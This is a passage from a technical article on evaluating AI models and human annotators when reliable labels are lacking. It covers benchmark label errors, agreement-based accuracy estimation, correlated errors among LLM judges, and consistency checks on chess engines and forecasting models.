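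This supports the certificates on SNLI, because models trained on its labels predicted the corrected label more often than the original when the original was doubtful. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large favoured the old labels, but the relabelled pairs are only about a sixth of the development set, so this preference would inflate its score on the whole set by about 0.6 points. If SemBERT behaved the same way on SNLI, the inflation would be too small to erase its four-point lead over the approximate bound.

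However, this test can't detect mistakes that nearly everyone makes. The new annotators were crowd workers like the old ones, so a misreading that most of them share would still become the majority label. Nie and colleagues also didn't relabel pairs on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed, except in a small pilot.

Some of these pairs may also have no correct answer. The new annotators split 50 to 50 over whether "The person is falling to safety" follows from a description of a person gliding with a parachute as the sun rises. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MNLI answers that had been scored as wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. Both bounds assume one correct answer per item, so they don't apply to pairs without one.

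### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Evidence from other tasks shows that inherited mistakes can be a much larger problem when the labels contain more systematic errors. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, took tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech and replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with wrong ones. They then trained a model on the altered data and scored it on both the altered test labels and the original ones.

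The model's accuracy against the experts stayed high when the wrong labels were random, because there was no pattern to learn, but when they were real human mistakes, the model learned some of them. In the harder versions of this test, its score on the damaged labels appeared to rise as the researchers added errors, while its accuracy against the experts steadily fell. The lower bound fails when the score is higher than the true accuracy. In the original data, a majority vote of crowd workers disagreed with the experts on about 20% of words, so such high error rates do occur.

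Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels in ten popular test sets were wrong on average. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five workers review each flagged item they checked. On the mislabelled images in two of these sets, larger image classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the test sets didn't change the models' overall ranking, because too few labels were wrong. But they calculated that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a smaller model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled images rose by six percentage points.

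Their method probably understates the problem. The algorithm flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. If the model has learned the annotators' mistake, it predicts the same wrong label, and the reviewers never see the item.

The lower bound is therefore most reliable for models that did not learn from the test's annotators or people like them, and for tasks in which human mistakes look random, as they probably do in counting shapes. The bound is least reliable when the annotators share a rule of thumb that a model can pick up from the wording or appearance of an item. A large lead over the upper bound gives some protection. On a yes/no task, the score can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong reference labels, so a six-point lead is safe if at most 5% of the labels are wrong.

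### Checking the assumptions, and choosing the comparison

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail and recommend collecting a few oracle labels to check them. They also advise using more annotators than there are possible answers.

Checking the lower bound takes many labels because only the items that the panel got wrong are informative. Suppose an evaluator gets oracle labels for 200 random items from a yes/no task and finds that the panel was wrong on 20, of which the model got 14 right. The true share of the panel's mistakes that the model gets right could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the evaluator can't be sure that it is above half. The evaluator also can't save labels by checking only the items on which the model and the panel disagree, because that would leave out the items on which the model repeats the panel's mistakes.

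It is easier to show that any overstatement is small. Among the 200 items, the model was right and the panel wrong on 14, and the model repeated the panel's mistake on 6. This puts the model's accuracy an estimated four points above its score, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 points below to 8.4 above. A model whose score was two points above the upper bound would pass even at the low end of that interval. But the same 200 labels could also be used to estimate the accuracy of both the model and the annotators directly, usually to within three to five points for the model. The bounds are most useful when the oracle can answer only a few dozen questions or none, and in that case only the most obvious failures of the assumptions can be detected.

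Even a valid certificate compares the model only with the average annotator, meaning one picked at random from the group. In the group with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 40%, the average is 80%, so a model that is right on 90% of items counts as superhuman even though two of the three annotators are always right. The average also depends on whom the evaluator hires. When Nie and colleagues recruited workers for their SNLI and MNLI labels, about 40% failed an entry test of five easy questions. Admitting those workers would have lowered the average accuracy and made it easier for a model to exceed.

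A panel is much harder to beat. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers supply another 100 labels for each of 200 doubtful SNLI pairs, and the second group's majority matched the first group's on 94% of them. RoBERTa-large matched the first group's majority on 78.7% of all the doubtful SNLI pairs. These figures measure agreement, and the second panel may have shared the first one's mistakes. But the method doesn't bound the accuracy of a majority vote, so it can't certify that a model is more accurate than the panel that supplied the labels.

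## Estimating accuracy from the pattern of disagreements

The bounds in the previous section can show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, but not how accurate either of them is. An evaluator who has at least three sources and assumes that their errors are independent can estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree with one another, without any oracle labels.

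### Three readers and no answer key

Suppose a program, a senior radiologist and a junior radiologist each classify 1,000 X-rays by whether they show a fracture. Half of the X-rays actually show one. Each of the three is as accurate on X-rays with a fracture as on those without one, and their errors are independent. The program's answers match the senior radiologist's on 74% of the X-rays and the junior radiologist's on 66%. The two radiologists agree on 62%.

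For two readers with accuracies a and b, the formula from the first section gives

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

If we double this and subtract one, the result factorises:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1).

Let a reader's skill be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The three agreements then give three equations:

program's skill × senior's skill = 0.48
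program's skill × junior's skill = 0.32
senior's skill × junior's skill = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the program's skill, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The program's skill is therefore 0.8, so the senior radiologist's is 0.6 and the junior's is 0.4. These correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

Two readers would not be enough to determine each reader's accuracy. They would agree 74% of the time if their accuracies were 90% and 80%, but also if both were 84.6%.

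The equations have a second solution, because 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. In this mirror image, the readers are right on 10%, 20% and 30% of the X-rays, and the true label of every X-ray is reversed. The votes would be exactly the same, so collecting more of them can't rule it out. The evaluator needs an assumption to choose between the solutions, and it is enough to assume that one of the three readers does better than chance. Each pair agrees more than half the time, so if one reader is better than chance, all are. A single oracle label on an X-ray where all three agree would also be strong evidence, because they are right with a probability of 98.8% under the first solution and 1.2% under the mirror image.

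With 1,000 X-rays, chance alone makes the program's estimated accuracy uncertain by about five percentage points either way, roughly the same uncertainty as an estimate from 145 oracle labels. The uncertainty grows if a reader is barely better than guessing. If the junior radiologist flipped a coin, the junior would agree with each of the other two readers 50% of the time, and the formula for the program's skill would divide zero by zero.

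### Unequal error rates

Real readers often miss fractures at one rate and raise false alarms at another, and the evaluator seldom knows how many X-rays show a fracture. With three readers, there are seven unknowns: the share of X-rays that show a fracture and two error rates for each reader. The readers' yes/no answers can combine in eight ways. Because the shares of the eight combinations add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. With two readers, there are five unknowns and only three independent shares.

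Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979, to estimate the accuracy of doctors from their reviews of medical charts. It works for any number of sources and possible answers. Bonagiri and colleagues build on it in their method for ranking AI systems, and their version has these steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's correct answer, and assume that every source is nearly always right.
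2. For each item, calculate the probability of each possible answer. Multiply how common that answer is by the probability that each source would have responded as it did if that answer were correct, then scale the results to add up to one.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate how common each answer is and how often each source gives each response. An item that is 70% likely to be a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
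4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop improving.

Suppose the program reports a fracture and neither radiologist does. If the program is 90% accurate and the radiologists are 80% and 70% accurate, the weight is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for a fracture and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for no fracture. The probability of a fracture is therefore 49%, so the program's vote counts for almost as much as the radiologists' votes combined.

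A simpler version of the calculation for the 1,000 X-rays starts by scoring the readers against the majority vote. The program matches the majority on 89%, the senior radiologist on 85% and the junior on 77%. After two rounds of steps 2 and 3, the estimates are 87.9%, 81.7% and 71.0%, and further rounds bring them towards 90%, 80% and 70%. Starting from the majority vote also steers the method away from the mirror image, as long as the majority is usually right.

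A year later, Hui and Walter solved the problem for two medical tests without a gold standard, meaning a test accurate enough to serve as an oracle. They used two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three facts, and the six together match the six unknowns: the disease rate in each population, and each test's sensitivity and specificity. The population where the disease is rare gives more information about specificity, because most positive results there are false alarms, while the other gives more about sensitivity because most of its positives are real cases.

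This requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations. If the disease is common in one population because patients there seek care late, their cases may be more advanced and easier to detect. The two tests must also have independent errors. Two blood tests that detect the same antibody could both miss a patient who hasn't produced it yet.

With many classifiers, there are far more agreement rates than unknowns. Ten classifiers have 45 pairwise agreement rates but, in the simplest case, only ten unknown skills. An evaluator can put 2 × agreement − 1 for every pair in a square table, where each entry should equal the product of the pair's skills. Spectral methods use the table's leading eigenvector to find the skills that best fit all the entries together, so one noisy agreement rate affects the estimates less. Parisi and colleagues introduced this approach, and Jaffe and colleagues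 developed it further. If error rates depend on which of the two answers is correct, a similar table can be used to rank the classifiers by their average accuracy on the two answers, but estimating the accuracies themselves requires further information, such as how often three classifiers vote the same way.

### Algebraic evaluation and its alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the equations for three yes/no classifiers exactly. Let p be the share of items whose correct answer is yes. Each classifier i has accuracy yᵢ on those items and nᵢ on the others. The share of items on which the first and third classifiers answer yes and the second answers no is then

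p × y₁ × (1 − y₂) × y₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − n₁) × n₂ × (1 − n₃).

The other seven combinations have similar equations. Together they reduce to a quadratic equation for p, with the two solutions

p = ½ × (1 ± T / √(4 × C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃ + T²)).

Here C₁₂ is the covariance between the first two classifiers' yes votes, which measures how much they vary together, and T is the corresponding quantity for all three. In the X-ray example, T is zero, so p is one half.

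Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, tested the method on 20,000 records from a US Census survey, using three small neural networks that predicted whether a person had a job. To keep their errors nearly independent, the networks learned from different people and different facts about them. Of the two solutions, the method picked the one with the higher total accuracy. The published counts of votes and correct answers give these overall accuracies:

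| Network | True accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Second | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Third | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The majority vote overestimated the accuracy of the two weaker networks by about nine points. The algebraic estimates were within a point, although they put the third network's accuracy on the rarer answer at 75.0% when it was 68.7%. The estimates also showed that whenever exactly two networks chose the rarer answer, the one that disagreed was more likely to be right. Using its answer on those items would have cut the number of wrong labels from 3,003 to 1,720. This was close to a best case, because Corrada-Emmanuel designed the networks for independence rather than accuracy.

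The method can also show that its assumption of independent errors is false. The true share of yes answers in a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the formula returns an irrational number, the classifiers' errors weren't exactly independent on that test. But almost any real data set will produce an irrational number. If the two radiologists had agreed on 621 X-rays instead of 620, the program's estimated accuracy would be irrational, yet it would differ from 90% by only 0.2 points. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, accept that this limits the check's practical use, since real classifiers nearly always share some errors.

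Impossible estimates are a more useful warning. If the radiologists had agreed on only 57% of the X-rays, the program's estimated accuracy would be 102%.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes a different alarm that doesn't assume independence. It starts with a required accuracy, such as more than 50% on the items whose correct answer is yes and more than 50% on the rest. It then checks, for every possible number of yes items, whether all the classifiers could meet the requirement. If no number allows this, at least one classifier must fall short.

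Suppose a classifier passes only if it is right on more than half of the questions whose correct answer is yes and more than half of those whose correct answer is no. Two classifiers answer the same 100 questions, and one says yes to 80 of them and the other to 20. If 60 or fewer of the correct answers are yes, the first classifier has said yes to at least half of the no questions, so it fails. If 40 or more are yes, the second has found at most half of them, so it fails. Every possible number falls into at least one of these ranges, so at least one classifier fails, whatever the questions are about and however the classifiers' errors are related.

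The proof doesn't identify which one. With this requirement, the alarm also goes off only if the two numbers of yes answers differ by at least half the number of test questions. And as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues stress, the alarm can never prove that classifiers work well, because classifiers that all fail in the same way don't set it off.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Now suppose the two radiologists trained at the same hospital and learned to overlook the same kind of fracture. They now agree on 67% of the X-rays instead of 62%. Nothing else changes, so their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, and the program's is still 90%.

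The third equation now has 0.34 on the right instead of 0.24. The program's squared skill becomes 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.34 = 0.452, and the estimates are:

| Reader | True accuracy | Estimate with 62% agreement | Estimate with 67% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 90% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Senior radiologist | 80% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Junior radiologist | 70% | 70.0% | 73.8% |

The best reader falls to second place. The method attributes the radiologists' extra agreement to accuracy, so it raises both their scores. But they still agree with the program only as often as before, so the method has to lower the program's score to fit that rate.

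Even a weak correlation between errors can do this. Both radiologists are wrong on 85 of the 1,000 X-rays, compared with 60 if their errors were independent, which is a correlation of only 0.14. The estimates still look reasonable, and an evaluator can't detect the problem from the agreements, because three skills can fit almost any three agreements. This is the most dangerous case when comparing a model with people, since people with similar training can raise one another's scores and lower the model's. Two similar models can likewise raise each other's scores and lower a person's.

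If every pair of readers shared errors to the same degree, the accuracy estimates would change, though the ranking might stay the same. With an error correlation of 0.39 between each pair, the estimates would be 91.2%, 90.5% and 82.5%. The program would still come first, but its ten-point lead over the senior radiologist would shrink to less than one point.

Shared errors also make voting less accurate. If the three readers' errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 90.2% of the X-rays, slightly more than the program alone. If the radiologists share their extra 25 mistakes, the vote is right on only 88.2%, and the evaluator would do better to use the program alone.

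### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

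People who had never met could still agree on wrong answers more often than random picks would, because a tempting wrong answer would attract many of them. But tempting answers don't explain why some pairs of models were much more alike in their errors than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. An evaluator who assembles a panel of the best available models may therefore be choosing the ones whose errors are most alike.

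Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 of the doubtful MNLI sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled with 100 annotators each. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the annotators' majority, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

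effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The average of the nine votes is thus about as noisy as the average of two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never make the average equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets, the panel was less accurate than its best member, with 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

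Many of these sentence pairs have no clear answer, so some of the shared "errors" could be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies and the correct choices are fixed in advance. The panel was worth 1.99 votes there, so ambiguous questions can't be the whole explanation. Kohli also tested whether difficulty was the cause by grouping the MNLI items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but this accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. Errors that sources share because an item is hard also harm estimation methods that assume independence just as much as other shared errors do.

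On MNLI, applying Dawid and Skene's method to the panel's votes produced labels that were right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than the plain majority vote. On one of the other data sets, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points. The method treats judges that often agree as reliable and gives them more weight, which is a mistake if they agree because they share errors.

The same pattern appeared in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%.

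Voting was still better than picking a model at random. The 15 models averaged about 75%, nearly ten points below the vote. Only four models beat the vote, and an evaluator with no answer key wouldn't know which four. Some of the shared errors may also have come from problems with the test, since several of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models hadn't seen, and one had a flawed answer option.

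Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen people guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions.

### When the consensus works as an answer key

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers showed four chatbots the eye charts that doctors use for patients who can't read, on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. Each chatbot worked in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, making eight combinations. The researchers took the most common answer across all eight as the consensus and measured how often each combination agreed with it. The correlation between this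 agreement and true accuracy was 0.998.

The agreement and accuracy percentages were also close. In fast mode, GPT agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of the letters and was right on 97.0%. For Grok the figures were 67.7% and 64.1%, and for Gemini 44.2% and 43.0%.

This happened because the consensus was nearly always right. If a consensus is right on every item, agreement with it equals accuracy. On Kohli's MNLI items, the consensus was right 72% of the time, so a perfect judge would have matched it on only 72% of them.

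The chatbots made many mistakes, but their mistakes tended to be different. When wrong, Gemini and fast-mode Grok usually answered "right", Claude "down", and GPT in reasoning mode "up". On the chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini in fast mode got every letter wrong. But they didn't usually give the same wrong answer, and GPT and Grok mostly read the chart correctly, so the correct answer could still be the most common. In the Colombian test, by contrast, nearly all the failing models chose the same wrong option.

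Other features of the study also raised the correlation. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%, so even a rough measure would have put the combinations in approximately the right order. The correlation is therefore little evidence that a consensus can separate two models at 97.0% and 96.6%. As Wasif and colleagues point out, each combination's answers also counted towards the consensus it was compared with. Finally, the consensus had to get only a handful of different questions right, because the 50,420 judgments came from just seven charts, four of which showed the same letter in the same position 61 times.

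Wasif and colleagues warn that a consensus is unreliable when models share a bias. Consensus could have been misleading in their own data because several chatbots tended to answer "right". This made them correct on the chart where every E pointed right, whether or not they had read it.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for asking independent sources, because the model can repeat the same mistake. On charts where every letter was the same, Gemini in fast mode gave all the letters the same answer in 96% of trials, but its accuracy was 43%.

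### Repairing the estimates

If only a few sources share errors, an evaluator can add a dependence term, an extra unknown for how much more often two sources agree than they would if their errors were independent. Estimating this term requires more sources. The three radiology readers give three pairwise agreement rates, just enough to estimate three accuracies. Suppose an emergency doctor from another hospital also reads the X-rays, with 75% accuracy and independent errors, which brings the number of agreement rates to six. The doctor agrees with the program on 70% of the X-rays, with the senior radiologist on 65% and with the junior on 60%.

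The evaluator estimates the program's accuracy at 90% when using the program, the doctor and either radiologist, but at 83.6% when using the program and both radiologists. These estimates conflict, and only the second set of three includes both radiologists, so the radiologists' errors are probably not independent. The evaluator can then estimate each radiologist's accuracy from sets that leave the other one out, which gives 80% and 70%. If their errors were independent, radiologists with those accuracies would agree on 62% of the X-rays. They actually agree on 67%, so the dependence term is five points.

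This repair fails when all the sources share a misconception. Suppose every X-ray has a popular answer, and that answer is wrong on 10% of them. The three original readers give the popular answer on 90%, 80% and 70% of the X-rays, and they depart from it independently. They would agree with one another on 74%, 66% and 62%, exactly as in the first example, so the method would again estimate their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%. But those figures are how often they give the popular answer, and their true accuracies would be 82%, 74% and 66%.

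Adding sources that follow the same popular answer would not reveal the problem, because every set of three would give consistent results. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. An error that all the judges share can't be distinguished from a real difference in quality without outside evidence or a further assumption.

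Choosing sources of different kinds makes a universal misconception less likely. The neural networks in the Census test had nearly independent errors because each received different facts about a person. A radiologist, a program and a blood test also rely on partly different evidence. Choosing models from different families helps much less. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between errors was 0.39 for models from different families, barely below the 0.44 for models from the same family. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

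Judges with different designs may still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second such classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of this overlap may come from the human labels, because Jev and the language models tended to give lower ratings than people did, which could reflect unwritten rating conventions. But neither classifier was an independent check on the language models. Evaluators should measure how often sources share errors instead of inferring it from how they were built.

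Measuring shared errors requires oracle labels, but a few can be informative. The items on which every source agrees are a good place to start, because an error that every source makes produces no disagreement. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An evaluator who checked 30 of those items at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one error, which would be very hard to reconcile with independence.

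Correcting the accuracies takes more labels than detecting the problem. In the example with the popular answer, 200 oracle labels on random X-rays would put the program's accuracy at about 82%, give or take five points, which is enough to reject the estimate of 90%. With only 50 labels, the margin would be about eleven points, which could easily be too wide to reject that false estimate. An evaluator with 200 labels could also use them to correct a judge directly, as an earlier section described.

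## Finding errors through contradictions and ruled-out answers

Besides comparing different sources' answers to the same items, as in the previous two sections, an evaluator can compare one source's answers to different items. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage. The evaluator can see this without knowing how good Argentina is. Specialists can also provide partial evidence by ruling out answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the problem isn't the heart.

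### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general method. The evaluator looks for a relation between inputs that forces a relation between their correct answers:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the inputs, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for the correct answers.

An evaluator can find errors without knowing any correct answer if a property P of the questions implies a property Q of their correct answers. For example, P could be "these two questions are the same question in different words", and Q would be "the two answers are the same". The evaluator must be able to check both P and Q. If P holds and a source's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

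The idea comes from software testing, where it is called metamorphic testing. A programmer testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees, but does know that it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees. If the program returns different values for the two angles, it has a bug.

Suppose a source answers 1,000 separate pairs of items, and the answers in 100 pairs contradict each other. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 100 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 5%. In general, if a share v of the pairs conflict, then

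share of wrong answers ≥ v / 2.

The pairs must not share answers, because one wrong answer that appears in ten pairs can cause ten contradictions. The bound also applies to both halves of the pairs taken together, so if the evaluator made the second half by rewording ordinary questions, all the errors could be in the answers to the reworded questions.

The same reasoning applies when two people answer the same item. Only one answer is correct, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Any two of the three annotators from the first section disagree on 32% of items, so their average error rate is at least 16% and their average accuracy is at most 84%. For these annotators, this limit is tighter than the strict bound of 88.7% from the section on agreement, and it also needs no assumption about how their errors are related. The strict bound becomes tighter at about 13 annotators.

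### Blunders by a superhuman chess program

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Few people could say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but a beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the correct rating if there are no pawns or castling. Neither does swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move, or playing the only legal move. The rating should also stay about the same after the program's recommended move, because the program is supposed to assume best play.

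For three of these checks, the researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of games. For rotations and mirrorings, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns. Each had at least eight pieces, too many for the tables of perfect play to cover.

| Change to the position | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror the board | 20.2% | 0.09% |
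| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |

When two ratings that should be equal differ by more than 0.5, at least one is more than 0.25 from the correct value. Ratings differed by this much in about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or mirrored positions. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended, because that move let White force checkmate.

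More computation reduced failures, but less than proportionally. When Fluri and colleagues let the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also replaced random positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random search. This method is good for finding faults, but its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary games because the algorithm selects positions that cause contradictions. Even the random positions without pawns are rare in master-level play.

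### Early results on forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by 2028, and checked whether the forecasts followed four rules. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Forecasts can't have running totals fall or sporting records get worse over time. Conditional forecasts must follow Bayes' rule, so the chance of A given B times the chance of B must equal the chance of B given A times the chance of A.

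The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on each check's scale. The last column gives GPT-4's results when the researchers instructed it to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
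| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Fluri and colleagues took the last row as a sign that more complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve, but part of its high failure rate comes from a stricter threshold, because the rows use different scales. For an event and its opposite, a violation of 0.2 means that the two probabilities add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as 0.2.

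The instruction to consider the opposite fixed only the rule it targeted. The other two rules each had about five more failures, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested bail decisions, where the outcome is often missing. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and ten altered versions of each that made the record clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Each contradiction shows that at least one of the 11 answers for that suspect was wrong. At least 78 of the 17,160 answers, or about 0.5%, were therefore wrong.

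### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters are also accurate, an evaluator could compare forecasters today instead of waiting for the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, this is

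violation = −2 × log( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) ).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both sums are ten points from 100%, but the measure gives 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because ten points matter more when one of the events is nearly certain not to happen.

Models with fewer contradictions had better Brier scores on average. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

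Results for newer models are similar. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked in separate sessions for the chances that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40.00% for one range, 38.33% for the next and 81.67% for the two combined, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. At those odds, someone could bet on each of the two ranges and against the combination, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it won, and make 1.1 cents whatever the share did.

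This guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so Andrews and Sarkar could confidently separate just 32 of the 105 pairs of models on accuracy, compared with 101 on consistency. The more consistent models also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. The study covers one kind of question, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

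A correlation across models also doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted but not on others, and its accuracy didn't improve. Making a model more accurate also may not make it more consistent on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained to forecast real events. Its contradictions fell by 15% overall on the guaranteed-profit measure, but contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the event's opposite rose by 46%.

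Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 22 points. They compared several repairs on questions from ForecastBench:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Remaining contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | 4.0% worse | None |
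| Move the forecasts as little as possible | 2.8% better | None |
| Average ten runs of the same question | 6.6% better | About half |
| Train a model on the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | 14% to 17% |

The two repairs that removed every contradiction helped accuracy the least. The trained model did best, but it had also learned from the outcomes of past questions, so its gain didn't come only from greater consistency. Without the written reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%.

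You can't tell from a contradiction which forecast is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong.

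If the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + g, subtracting g/2 from each lowers their average Brier score by exactly g²/4, whether or not the event happens. For the GPT-5.1 forecaster, this improvement averages about 0.012. Its Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, so contradictions of this kind account for only a small part of that score. Much of the rest comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

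Consistency is therefore useful for quickly screening forecasters before outcomes are known, especially if they differ greatly in skill, but it is too weak to rank two good forecasters.

### Why passing proves little

A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all the checks that Leela sometimes failed. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

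Real sources can also be consistently wrong. Suppose a source is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and the evaluator asks each one in two wordings. If its mistakes on the two wordings are independent, it contradicts itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions, which proves an error rate of at least 16%. If it makes the same mistakes on both wordings, it never contradicts itself, so the check detects none of its errors even though its error rate is still 20%.

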